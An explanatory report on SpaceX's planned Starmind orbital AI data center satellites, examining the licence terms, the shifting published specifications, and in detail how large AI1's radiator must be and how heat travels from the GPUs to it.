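# Heat, radiation and latency: the engineering obstacles to SpaceX's Starmind orbital AI data centers

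## What is Starmind, and what did its critics say in July 2026?

Starmind is a plan by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, to run artificial intelligence (AI) computing on satellites instead of in data centers on the ground. The full constellation would have up to a million satellites. Each would carry about as many AI chips as one rack in an ordinary data center, get its electricity from solar panels and release its heat through a large radiator. The satellites would send their results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing satellite internet network. The first satellite design, called AI1, has not flown as of early December 2026.

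SpaceX wants to put AI data centers in orbit for the electricity. On the project's website, *Starmind*, the company argues that satellites are the fastest way to add AI computing because new sources of power are so hard to find on Earth. A solar panel above the atmosphere loses nothing to weather and very little to night. According to CNN's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026), it can produce up to eight times as much electricity as a panel on the ground. The advantage is much smaller over a panel in a desert than over one under cloudy northern skies.

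The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which suit AI models because they carry out many simple calculations at once. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reports that each satellite will carry roughly 72 of them. They come from NVIDIA, the largest maker of such chips, whose NVL72 is a rack-sized computer of 72 linked GPUs. SpaceX also plans to make its own chips with Musk's car company, Tesla, at a plant named Terafab. SpaceX will not delay AI1 until that plant is ready, and it says the satellite can take computing modules from any supplier.

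A single rack is more useful for inference than for training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, using large amounts of data, and it usually requires thousands of chips working in sync. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and one rack can do a lot of it alone. Training a large model on Starmind would require many satellites to exchange data in orbit. SpaceX describes "localized" computing whose results are sent to Earth, which fits inference much better.

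### An orbit almost always in sunlight

AI1 is to fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes nearly over the poles and whose plane keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. The plane of an ordinary orbit would drift relative to the Sun as Earth moved around it, so a satellite that began the year in full light would later spend a third of each orbit in the dark. A sun-synchronous orbit avoids this drift by using the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge, which slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At a height of 600 km, a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator makes the plane turn just under one degree a day, which keeps pace with the Sun.

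Designers can still choose the angle. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) describes the version that suits orbital data centers, the dawn-dusk orbit. A satellite in this orbit crosses the equator at six in the morning and six in the evening, local time. It follows the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side.

Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite spends some time in Earth's shadow. Engadget puts AI1's time in sunlight at 98 percent, which leaves about a week of darkness a year. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a dawn-dusk satellite at 600 km avoids the shadow for about nine months, then passes through it on every orbit for the three months around one solstice. At worst, it spends about 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in the dark, when it must run on batteries or slow its chips. Over the year, a satellite at 600 km is in darkness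 roughly 4 percent of the time; the 98 percent figure fits an altitude nearer 850 km. SpaceX therefore slightly overstates the sunlight when it advertises "continuous solar power", especially for the lower satellites.

### From application to design

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied for the constellation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the radio frequencies satellites use. The FCC opened the application to public comment on 4 February. SpaceX was already describing a network that would carry its main traffic over optical links between its own satellites and onward to Starlink.

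Four months later, on Monday 8 June, SpaceX posted a video of the satellite, AI1. Quartz (2026) called the video investors' clearest look yet at the technology central to the company's upcoming share sale. SpaceX confirmed the name Starmind the same month. The project's website appeared in July; Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a vendor's guide to the project, dates its specifications to about 9 July.

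The June and July figures agree. Quartz reported a satellite 70 meters from tip to tip, with a compute payload (the chips and their supporting electronics) that draws 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The cooling system is a liquid radiator with redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, the grains of rock that strike objects in orbit. TechSpot gave the radiator's area as up to 110 square meters.

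The published figures for the satellite then grew. On 4 August SpaceX announced its partnership with NVIDIA, and Musk explained the choice to investors on an earnings call early that month. In its report on that news, Engadget gave the satellite 175 kilowatts of computing, a 210-kilowatt solar array and a radiator of 1,700 square feet, or 158 square meters. On 2 October Jin (2026) reported in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, on a Russian technology site, that the solar panels would exceed 250 kilowatts and the wingspan would exceed 75 meters.

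| Specification | June and July 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Height, deployed | 20 m | |
| Wingspan | 70 m | over 75 m (Jin, October) |
| Compute payload, peak | 150 kW | |
| Compute payload, average | 120 kW | 175 kW (Engadget, August) |
| Solar array | 150 kW | 210 kW (Engadget, August); over 250 kW (Jin, October) |
| Radiator | 110 m² | 158 m² (Engadget, August) |
| Compute power per ton of satellite | 70 kW | |

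SpaceX probably enlarged the design after July, because the August figures are consistent with one another. Compared with the July design, average computing power is up by 46 percent, the radiator by 44 percent and the solar array by 40 percent. If 175 kilowatts were the new peak instead of the new average, computing power would have risen by only 17 percent, and SpaceX would have had little reason to add so much radiator. Reporters may still have garbled the figures. Engadget reported "up to 175kW" of computing power "on average", which mixes a maximum with a mean, and SpaceX's website still lists 70 meters, a peak of 150 kilowatts and an average of 120 kilowatts.

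The larger array also leaves power for pumps, lasers and charging a battery. The first design, from June, had none to spare at full load, because the chips drew all 150 kilowatts the panels produced. The new panels produce 210 kilowatts and the chips draw 175, which leaves 35 kilowatts.

Most likely, then, AI1 grew between mid-July and late August, perhaps to suit the NVIDIA rack, and the website has not been updated. The October figures may reflect another enlargement or a different way of rating the same panels, for example when new instead of after years of wear. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gave the span in late November as 70 to 75 meters, which covers both versions. When checking whether the satellite can work, it helps to keep the July and August figures separate, because pairing the August chips with the July radiator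 produces a cooling shortage that neither version of the design has.

The schedule has changed more than the specifications. After the website appeared, Notebookcheck expected the first prototypes early in 2027 and volume manufacturing later that year. On the August earnings call Musk promised only that launches would begin in 2027, and by 24 August the first were planned for the fourth quarter. SpaceX says on its website that its Gigasat factory in Bastrop, Texas, could allow deployment of thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". If both dates are right, the first flight and the start of mass deployment will fall within the same few months, leaving little time to learn from a prototype before building the next thousand. The date also depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which is still in development, because AI1 is too big for Falcon 9, the company's main rocket.

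### What the license allows

The FCC granted the application on 25 November 2026 in order DA 26-1273. According to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), the order allows up to 1,000,000 satellites in six shells between 500 and 1,002 km, and requires no bond that SpaceX would forfeit if it failed to build them. Canales discloses having once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that had asked the FCC to refuse the application, but other accounts agree on the terms.

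According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for dealing with dead satellites only for the two altitude bands entirely below 600 km. The other four bands begin at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must file a license modification with a final debris plan before using them. The FCC normally wants a spent satellite to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX asked for the option to park some of the higher satellites in disposal orbits around Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC deferred that request.

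This restriction covers most of the project, because SpaceX's layout, as Canales notes, places nearly all the satellites above 600 km. Dawn-dusk orbits also come closest to permanent sunlight in the higher bands. For now, SpaceX has clearance to deploy in the part of its plan with the fewest satellites.

The deadlines are lenient at first but become very demanding. SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by 25 November 2033, six years after its own target for the first launches. It must have 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. The last stage alone means adding about 680 satellites a day for two years. In the prospectus for its share sale, SpaceX set a further goal of deploying 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says "will require thousands of launches per year". At 120 kilowatts a satellite, that is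 about 830,000 satellites a year, most of the licensed constellation. With the larger August design, it would be about 570,000. By Canales's count, US authorities have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year.

The FCC was mainly concerned with radio, which Starmind uses as a backup. If a satellite's lasers fail, operators on the ground can still track it and send it commands in two frequency bands listed by David (2026) in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*. The agency found that the grant would serve the public interest by letting SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology", but it declined to judge whether orbital data centers can cover their costs. The license is not a technical endorsement, because it leaves SpaceX to determine whether the chips will stay cool and keep working.

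### The objections of July 2026

By mid-July, SpaceX had published a power figure and a wingspan for the satellite, and a figure for the radiator's area was circulating, so critics had specific details to assess. SpaceX had also just sold shares to the public, which gave the investment press a reason to ask whether the satellites would work. The technology news site Ars Technica discussed the engineering on 15 July, and a paper by Kees van Berkel from the same period examined how the distance between satellites slows AI work. Trade and investment publications also published criticism.

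Three engineering problems recurred in this criticism. The first is heat. A vacuum carries none away, so the radiator has to emit all the heat from the chips. The second is radiation, which causes errors in chips and gradually wears them out. The third is communication, because satellites exchange data far more slowly than racks side by side in a building.

Engadget cites a July brief in which Bain, a management consultancy, said launches must cost between $50 and $100 per kilogram for orbital data centers to be economical. Launching on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram. Cost is a separate problem, but it makes the other three harder to solve, because the obvious engineering remedies (more radiator, thicker shielding, spare chips) all add weight.

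Much of this criticism predated July. Quartz, reporting on the June video, described heat as long considered among the thorniest obstacles to computing in orbit. The radiation objection goes back at least to February, when Benjamin Lee, a professor of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget that the most advanced chips are also the most prone to corrupted data, because their transistors are smaller. Lee said that constantly detecting and correcting errors would make a computer in orbit slower than the same computer on the ground, though he did not predict that radiation would make the project fail. SpaceX's decision in August to fly NVIDIA's newest design made his warning more relevant than it had been in February, when nobody outside the company knew which chips AI1 would carry.

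Opponents also filed petitions with the FCC, which SpaceX answered on 16 March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The FCC eventually turned down Viasat, Amazon's satellite internet business and the American Astronomical Society. The first two compete with SpaceX in satellite communications, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them. The astronomers' complaint was about the night sky, and GeekRadar reports that it included a worry that heat from orbiting computers will interfere with infrared telescopes. This bears directly on the engineering, because a radiator that works well appears bright to an infrared telescope.

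SpaceX's general reply is that the hard parts already exist. In the June video, Musk said that "there's not some magic that's necessary that doesn't exist" and that much of the technology came from Starlink V3, the newest generation of the company's internet satellites. According to TechSpot, that technology includes solar arrays and thermal-management systems. Ian Dahl, a SpaceX engineer, described AI1 as simpler than a Starlink satellite because it lacks the large flat antennas that serve customers on the ground. SpaceX makes this case on its website under the heading "Proven Technology".

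The company was more careful in its prospectus, where overstatement is punishable by law, and warned investors that the technology for orbital computing is unproven. This is compatible with Musk's remark, which was about the components. Solar cells, pumps, lasers and GPUs all exist, and no law of physics forbids putting them on one spacecraft. The prospectus warning is about the assembled satellite, which has never run. Musk's remark is therefore true but a rather weak answer to the July critics, few of whom claimed that a component was missing. They doubted that the components would work at this size, for years, with no one on hand to fix them. Dahl's comparison has a similar weakness, because removing the antennas does simplify the satellite, but none of the critics were worried about the antennas.

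Both sides agree that a satellite sheds its heat by radiation. SpaceX lists cooling as an advantage because heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space", so a satellite needs none of the chillers, fans and cooling towers that consume power in a data center on the ground. The critics reply that radiation is the only way for the heat to escape, so cooling depends entirely on whether the radiating panel is big enough.

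## How large a radiator does AI1 need?

Heat leaves an object in three ways. In conduction, it passes between materials that touch. In convection, a moving fluid such as air or water carries it away. In radiation, the object emits electromagnetic waves, mostly infrared at everyday temperatures, which carry energy away. A data center on the ground ultimately relies on convection, releasing its heat into outdoor air or evaporating water. Ten cubic meters of air a second, warmed by ten degrees, would carry away the 120 kilowatts that AI1's chips draw on average.

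Only radiation can cool a satellite for years. Conduction and convection carry heat from AI1's chips to its radiator, but they can't carry it away from the satellite, which touches nothing and has no air around it. A spacecraft can shed heat for short periods by boiling water and venting the steam, as the Space Shuttle did, but at 120 kilowatts this would use more than four tons of water a day.

### Why cold space cools things slowly

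A hot computer in orbit would cool slowly, even though the sky away from the Sun and Earth has a temperature of about −270 °C. How fast an object cools depends on how much matter is there to take the heat, as well as on how cold the surroundings are. A hot object dropped into cold water cools quickly because huge numbers of molecules strike it every second and carry away some of its energy. In orbit there are almost no molecules to do this. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason.

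Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the space construction company Rendezvous Robotics, made this correction at a conference covered in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality*. Ekblaw compared the computers to "little volcanoes of servers" whose heat is very hard to remove.

The cold sky does help the radiator in one way, by sending almost no radiation back. If the whole sky were as warm as the radiator, the radiator would absorb as much energy as it emitted and provide no cooling.

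### The radiation law, applied to AI1

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat. The chip uses the energy to move electric charge through its transistors and wires, which warms them. The satellite's lasers send a little energy away as light, but *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats that loss as negligible. The radiator must therefore shed about as many watts as the chips draw.

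The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εAσT⁴

- P is the power radiated, in watts.
- ε (emissivity) compares the surface with a perfect emitter, which scores 1. Good radiator coatings score about 0.9.
- A is the emitting area, in square meters.
- σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- T is the surface temperature in kelvins (K), which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

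Temperature is by far the most important quantity in sizing the radiator, because the heat emitted rises with its fourth power. A radiator at 385 K is only 10 percent hotter than one at 350 K but emits 46 percent more heat per square meter, so it can be about a third smaller.

The published radiator area for the July design is up to 110 square meters, a figure that also appears in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*. This could be the area of the panel or its total emitting surface. A flat panel that stands clear of the satellite emits from both faces, so a panel of 110 square meters has 220 square meters of emitting surface.

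With both faces counted and an emissivity of 0.9, εAσ comes to 0.9 × 220 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing 120,000 watts by that number gives 1.07 × 10¹⁰, whose fourth root is 322. The radiator would settle at 322 K, or 48 °C. The same steps give the other temperatures:

| Heat load and published area | Area is one panel, both faces emitting | Area is the whole emitting surface |
|---|---|---|
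| July average: 120 kW, 110 m² | 322 K (48 °C) | 382 K (109 °C) |
| July peak: 150 kW, 110 m² | 340 K (67 °C) | 404 K (131 °C) |
| August average: 175 kW, 158 m² | 323 K (50 °C) | 384 K (111 °C) |

The right-hand column is implausible because the radiator would be hotter than the chips it was cooling. In a post on X in January 2026, Musk gave 370 K (97 °C) as the temperature at which GPUs are designed to operate. That may be too high, since *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research organization Forethought, reports that modern chips automatically slow down at 83 to 85 °C.

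Moving heat from a cooler object to a hotter one requires a heat pump, the working part of any refrigerator or chiller. Even a perfect heat pump would need about 22 kilowatts to move 120 kilowatts of heat from coolant at 50 °C to a radiator at 109 °C, and a real one might need twice as much. SpaceX advertises AI1 as needing no chillers, so the 110 square meters is almost certainly the size of a panel that emits from both faces. The same goes for the August figure of 158 square meters.

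SpaceX has kept the ratio of power to radiator area about the same since its earliest design. isstracker.pl's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* describes an "AI Sat Mini" that Musk presented before AI1, with 100 kilowatts for its processors and about 100 square meters of radiator. That is one kilowatt per square meter of panel, compared with 1.1 in both versions of AI1. The August enlargement left the radiator's temperature almost unchanged.

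### Sunlight and the warmth of Earth

A real radiator also absorbs heat, which it has to emit along with the heat from the chips. The Sun delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces it directly, more than AI1's chips supply to each square meter of panel.

Designers limit the absorbed sunlight in two ways. The first is a white coating. Forethought uses figures for AZ-93, a spacecraft paint that absorbs 9 percent of sunlight but has an emissivity of 0.92. A surface can absorb little sunlight and still radiate heat well because sunlight is mostly visible and near-infrared light, while a warm panel emits at much longer wavelengths.

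The second is orientation. If the radiator is at right angles to the solar wings, pointing the wings straight at the Sun turns the radiator edge-on to it. The satellite can hold this orientation throughout a dawn-dusk orbit.

Earth's heat is harder to avoid, because Earth fills about 30 percent of the sky seen from 600 km and gives off roughly 230 watts of infrared per square meter. White paint doesn't help. Earth's infrared has nearly the same wavelengths as the radiator's own, and a surface that emits well at a given wavelength absorbs equally well at it. A panel absorbs some of this heat in any position, but less upright than flat. Upright, with its edge toward the ground, it absorbs about 52 watts per square meter on each face. Lying flat, it absorbs about 174 on its lower face and none on its upper face, an average of 87.

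A reasonable allowance for absorbed heat is 75 watts per square meter on each face of AI1's radiator, which covers Earth's infrared, some sunlight reflected from Earth and some warmth from the satellite's own solar panels. Over 220 square meters, this adds 16.5 kilowatts and raises the radiator's temperature at average load from 322 K to 332 K (59 °C). At the peak load of 150 kilowatts, the radiator reaches 349 K (76 °C).

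Bad pointing would be worse. If one face of the panel faced the Sun directly, fresh white paint would absorb another 13 kilowatts, and the radiator would warm to 67 °C under the average load. If the paint had darkened with age and absorbed 30 percent of sunlight, the radiator would reach 83 °C, the temperature at which the chips begin to slow down. Good pointing therefore becomes more important as the paint darkens.

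The choice of orbit has a smaller effect. SpaceX asked the FCC for altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, in sun-synchronous orbits and orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Moving from 500 to 1,000 km would cool the radiator by about two degrees, because Earth looks smaller from higher up. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would pass over the fully sunlit side of Earth on every circuit, but the reflected light would add only about 9 watts per square meter on each face while the paint is fresh.

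### Why the radiator must run cooler than the chips

Heat flows only from hotter to cooler, so the radiator must be cooler than the chip. Turyshev lists temperature drops through the chip's packaging, into the cold plate (a metal block with coolant running through it), along the coolant loop and across the radiator panel. If the radiator is at 350 K (77 °C), the chip is hotter than that by the sum of these drops, which leaves very little margin before it reaches the temperature at which chips slow down.

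Forethought estimates that the coolant in direct liquid cooling runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, and concludes that coolant is useful up to perhaps 40 to 60 °C. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* states that Rubin servers, the generation planned for AI1, can take coolant at up to 45 °C. If the coolant enters the servers at 45 °C and leaves about ten degrees warmer, the radiator can average at most 50 °C.

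The area that AI1 needs follows from that temperature. These figures assume a panel that emits from both faces, an emissivity of 0.9 and 75 watts per square meter absorbed on each face:

| Average radiator temperature | Panel for 120 kW | Panel for 150 kW | Panel for 175 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 144 m² | 180 m² | 210 m² |
| 50 °C | 125 m² | 156 m² | 182 m² |
| 60 °C | 108 m² | 135 m² | 158 m² |
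| 70 °C | 95 m² | 119 m² | 138 m² |
| 97 °C (370 K) | 68 m² | 85 m² | 99 m² |

At 50 °C, AI1 needs about 15 percent more radiator area than either published version has. At 60 °C, both published panels are almost exactly the right size. SpaceX may therefore be planning to run its coolant about ten degrees warmer than NVIDIA allows on the ground. That could well be possible, because AI1 will not carry an ordinary server rack. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a version of the rack built for space, with the same 72 GPUs in about a third of the usual volume. The smaller volume doesn't reduce the radiator area needed, which depends on power, but a purpose-built system could have a higher temperature limit.

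The easiest way to shrink the radiator is to use chips that tolerate more heat, so that it can run hotter. Raising the radiator's temperature from 50 to 70 °C would save about a quarter of its area. But hotter transistors leak more current, which wastes power and produces more heat, and they tend to wear out sooner.

The peak figure looks like a limit for short bursts. At a steady 150 kilowatts, the July radiator would sit at 76 °C, only seven to nine degrees below the temperature at which chips slow down. In Forethought's estimate, that gap needs to be at least 15 degrees. The satellite could run at its peak until its coolant and metal warmed up, and would then have to reduce power.

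Neither version of the radiator could adequately cool a Rubin rack at full power. When Musk presented AI1 in June, he compared its computing power to that of an older NVIDIA rack, the GB300, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 140 kilowatts on the ground. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's plan for data centers, specifies 227 kilowatts of cooling for the newer rack. That figure probably includes a safety margin, but with 227 kilowatts of heat the August radiator would reach 80 °C. SpaceX must either keep the rack well below 227 kilowatts or build a larger radiator.

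The October figures lead to the same choice. Jin gives an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts, with peaks of about 250 when batteries help. The August panel could easily handle 160 kilowatts, but 210 kilowatts would need about 190 square meters at 60 °C.

### How independent estimates compare

AI1's radiator looks far too small compared with those on the International Space Station. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, the station sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator, or 166 watts per square meter. AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much per square meter.

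Most of that gap comes from temperature. The station's cooling system serves a crew as well as machines, and Forethought notes that its ammonia leaves the radiators at about −40 °C. By the radiation law, a panel that sheds 166 watts per square meter has an average temperature of −37 °C, assuming the same absorbed heat as for AI1. At that temperature, nearly half of what the panel emits offsets what it absorbs, compared with about an eighth for AI1 at 59 °C. The station is therefore a poor guide to the area AI1 needs, but still a useful guide to how difficult large radiators are to build.

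Three studies from 2026 directly estimate radiator sizes for orbital computing, and their results differ widely until they are put on the same basis. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gives the smallest estimate, 38 square meters of emitting surface, counting both faces, for 40 kilowatts. At that ratio, AI1's 120 kilowatts would need a two-sided panel of only 56 square meters. Van Berkel uses Musk's 370 K as the radiator's temperature, which allows no temperature drop between chip and panel, and for simplicity assumes that the panel emits perfectly and absorbs no heat. Correcting the emissivity and adding absorbed heat increases the panel to 68 square meters. Then lowering the temperature to 50 °C increases it to 125, so temperature accounts for most of the difference.

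Van Berkel also compared the estimate with pictures of Starlink's V2 mini satellites, whose radiators looked two to three times smaller than the calculation required. This is only weak evidence that a smaller radiator could be enough for AI1. Van Berkel estimated the 40 kilowatts from the size of the solar panels, and suggests that the panels may be less efficient than assumed or that some of the power goes into batteries.

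Turyshev's estimate is far larger than van Berkel's, at 2,500 square meters of emitting surface for one megawatt of computing. Scaled down to 120 kilowatts, that is 300 square meters, or a two-sided panel of 150 square meters. Turyshev assumes a fairly hot radiator, at 350 K, and at that temperature the panel would need only 78 square meters if it had to radiate only the heat from computing and nothing blocked or warmed it. Turyshev also adds 25 percent more heat for power conversion, pumps and other equipment, which raises the area to 98 square meters. It rises to 115 because other parts of the satellite are assumed to block some of the radiator's view of the sky, and to 150 because each face is assumed to absorb 150 watts of heat per square meter.

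The last two steps probably overlap, since the satellite's own structure counts twice, once for blocking the radiator's view and once for heating it. The extra 25 percent deserves more attention, because SpaceX's power figures cover only the compute payload. If all 35 kilowatts of the August design's spare solar power reached the radiator as heat, it would run at 74 °C instead of 60 °C. The true temperature should be lower, because some equipment can shed heat from its own surfaces.

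Forethought's radiator is the coolest of the three. Each square meter of panel sheds 633 watts at 20 °C or 866 watts at 40 °C, so AI1 would need 190 or 139 square meters. Forethought still considers cooling "surprisingly manageable" because it expects large panels to be light and cheap. At 60 °C, its formula gives 105 square meters, close to SpaceX's 110.

The formula wrongly applies the paint's 9 percent absorption of sunlight to Earth's infrared, of which the paint absorbs about 92 percent. It also counts Earth's heat on only one face. Both errors understate the absorbed heat, but the formula also overstates it by assuming that one face is always in full sun, which good pointing avoids. Correcting all three lowers the absorbed heat only slightly, from Forethought's 137 watts per square meter of panel to about 125.

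Compared on the same basis, the studies do not contradict SpaceX's radiator size, but they leave little spare capacity. A panel of 110 square meters can cool 120 kilowatts of chips if the coolant runs hot, the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun and the rest of the satellite adds little heat. If any of these conditions is not met, the chips will have to run slower.

### Does orbit save cooling power?

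According to SpaceX's website, AI1 will "reduce cooling power overhead by an order of magnitude" compared with data centers on the ground. This claim is about the electricity used for cooling, not the size of the radiator. A radiator emits infrared without using power, so a satellite can save most of the energy spent on cooling and still need a panel of more than 100 square meters.

Forethought estimates that Google and Meta, among the most efficient data center operators, spend 7 to 10 percent of their electricity on cooling. At that rate, cooling a rack that draws 120 kilowatts takes roughly 9 to 13 kilowatts. The claimed tenfold reduction would leave about one kilowatt for AI1's pumps and controls, which is plausible because the satellite has no fans or chillers to run. This figure can be checked once SpaceX publishes AI1's pump power.

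However, the saving is small compared with the satellite's total power, and it may be shrinking. The warm coolant that helps AI1's radiator also helps data centers on Earth, because outdoor air can cool liquid at 45 °C in most weather. An engineering source quoted by DataCentreNews UK says that a well-designed site in the right climate needs no refrigeration, only large outdoor coils, although hotter places may still need chillers at peak times. Compared with such a site, AI1 would mainly save fan power, because both would need pumps. A tenfold saving is therefore most likely against data centers that are older or in hotter places, and least likely against new ones built in cool places for the same NVIDIA chips.

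## How would the heat get from the chips to the radiator?

AI1's heat starts in chips a few centimeters across and has to spread over a radiator panel that measures up to 110 square meters in the July design. A closed, pumped loop of liquid coolant carries the heat most of the way. The temperature drops at every step, and the greater the total drop, the larger the radiator has to be.

### From the silicon to the coolant

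A GPU does its computing in the die, a thin piece of silicon that holds the transistors. NVIDIA's recent large GPUs each have about 16 square centimeters of this silicon. If AI1's 72 GPUs use four-fifths of its 120 kilowatts, each one releases about 1,300 watts, or 83 watts per square centimeter of silicon. The radiator sheds about 0.11 watts per square centimeter of panel, so the heat leaving the silicon is about 750 times as concentrated. Peike Li's *Space Is a Thermos, Not a Freezer* puts the ratio for a GPU at about 1,000.

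This concentration makes the chips harder to cool than you would expect from the satellite's total power. The temperature drop across a layer of material is proportional to the heat passing through each square centimeter of it. Thermal paste fills the tiny gaps between a chip and the metal that cools it. Under a GPU, the temperature drops about 8 degrees across a layer of paste only a twentieth of a millimeter thick, whereas it would drop a hundredth of a degree across the same layer on the radiator.

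The heat is also uneven within each chip. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI processors can form hotspots, for example around their arithmetic units or memory controllers, even when the spacecraft's average temperature is safe. A chip has to slow down when its hottest point reaches its temperature limit, so the cooling must be designed for the hotspots.

Heat passes from the die through thermal paste into a cold plate, where coolant flowing through fine channels absorbs it. Forced liquid cooling works essentially the same way in orbit as on the ground, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites*, except that the liquid must then carry the heat to a radiator.

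### From the coolant to the radiating surface

To carry 120 kilowatts while warming by 10 degrees, the coolant must flow at nearly three liters a second if it is water, or about four if it is liquid ammonia. It runs out to the panel and through tubes bonded to it. Heat spreads sideways through the panel from each tube, so the surface is coolest midway between tubes. In an aluminum sheet one millimeter thick, the midpoint would be about 7 degrees cooler than the metal at the tubes if the tubes were 10 centimeters apart, and more than 20 degrees cooler if they were 20 centimeters apart.

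Typical engineering values give a rough total for the whole route:

| Step | Assumed design | Temperature lost |
|---|---|---|
| Through the die | three-quarters of a millimeter of silicon | 5 °C |
| Die to cold plate | 0.05 mm of thermal paste | 8 °C |
| Cold plate to coolant | copper with fine channels | 8 °C |
| Warmest coolant to average coolant | 10-degree rise through the servers | 5 °C |
| Coolant to radiator tube | 1 cm tubes | 3 °C |
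| Tube to average panel surface | 1 mm aluminum, tubes 10 cm apart | 5 °C |
| Total | | 34 °C |

On these figures, the warmest chips would run at about 93 °C with the July radiator, which averages 59 °C at 120 kilowatts. That is roughly 10 degrees too hot for chips that slow down at 83 to 85 °C, but acceptable for chips that tolerate the 97 °C Musk has mentioned.

Better parts could recover the 10 degrees. Replacing the paste with liquid metal would recover about 6, and halving the distance between tubes would recover 3 or 4. Forethought is counting on carbon-fiber panels, which can spread heat better than aluminum. Prototypes have reached the necessary conductivity, but nobody has deployed such panels at the size an orbital data center needs. Doubling the flow through the same pipes would lower the temperature of the warmest chips by only 2 or 3 degrees but take about seven times the pump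 power, which would use up much of the saving SpaceX advertises over cooling on the ground.

### What SpaceX has published

SpaceX has said little about the cooling system beyond that it has a liquid radiator, redundant pumped loops and shielding. On a slide in June, it called the radiator "deployable", meaning it folds up for launch. According to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, the shielding is meant to stop both micrometeoroids and orbital debris. The cooling section of SpaceX's Starmind page covers the energy saved and does not mention coolant, pumps or leaks.

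The June video did not explicitly name the coolant either, according to the blog paserbyp. TechSpot considers ammonia more plausible than water. Ammonia is a common choice for spacecraft because it freezes only at −78 °C. But it would need a pressure of about 26 atmospheres to stay liquid at 60 °C, and it corrodes copper, the usual metal for cold plates. SpaceX could make the cold plates from another metal, or run a separate liquid past the chips and pass its heat to the ammonia through a heat exchanger, which would add a few degrees to the temperature drop between the chips and the radiator.

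More is known about the chip end of the loop. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, its rack for orbital data centers. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes 18 computing blades and nine switching blades that plug into a shared board, which replaces the cables inside the rack. Fitting the same chips into a third of the volume shortens the pipes between them but triples the heat released per liter. NVIDIA has published a peak speed of 3.6 exaflops (3.6 billion billion calculations a second) in a low-precision format, but no figure for the speed the rack can sustain in orbit.

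SpaceX showed AI1's radiator along with the satellite. That makes AI1 a poor example of the habit that *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor* (Cefalo, July 2026) criticizes, in which spacecraft programs tend to ask late where the heat will go. SpaceX also says it is designing Kyber Galaxy jointly with NVIDIA (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), so the two companies can match the cold plates to the loop.

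When SpaceNews asked about heat in March, Musk replied that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space". Tom's Hardware reports that he pointed to the company's more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. Their record is good evidence that SpaceX can build thermal hardware in bulk and keep it working without repairs, but it is weaker evidence about a loop of AI1's size. Van Berkel roughly estimates that a current Starlink satellite handles only a third of AI1's average power. Much of a Starlink satellite's heat also comes from antennas and radio equipment spread over a broad, flat body, and very little comes from anything as concentrated as a GPU.

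### Pumps or heat pipes

The main alternative to a pumped loop is the heat pipe, a sealed tube with a little liquid inside. The liquid boils at the hot end, the vapor flows to the cold end and condenses, and fine grooves or a wick draw the liquid back. A heat pipe has no moving parts and needs no power. Google chose heat pipes for Project Suncatcher, its design for a cluster of AI satellites.

The longer a heat pipe is, the less heat it can carry, because the force that draws the liquid back is small. A common type for spacecraft, an aluminum tube about a centimeter thick with ammonia inside, can carry roughly 100 to 300 watts over one meter. Over five meters it can carry only 20 to 60 watts, so AI1 would need between 2,000 and 6,000 of them. Heat pipes therefore suit a satellite whose chips are spread out, each close to its own patch of radiator. AI1 packs its chips into one small box and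 has a radiator many meters long, so a pump is the natural choice.

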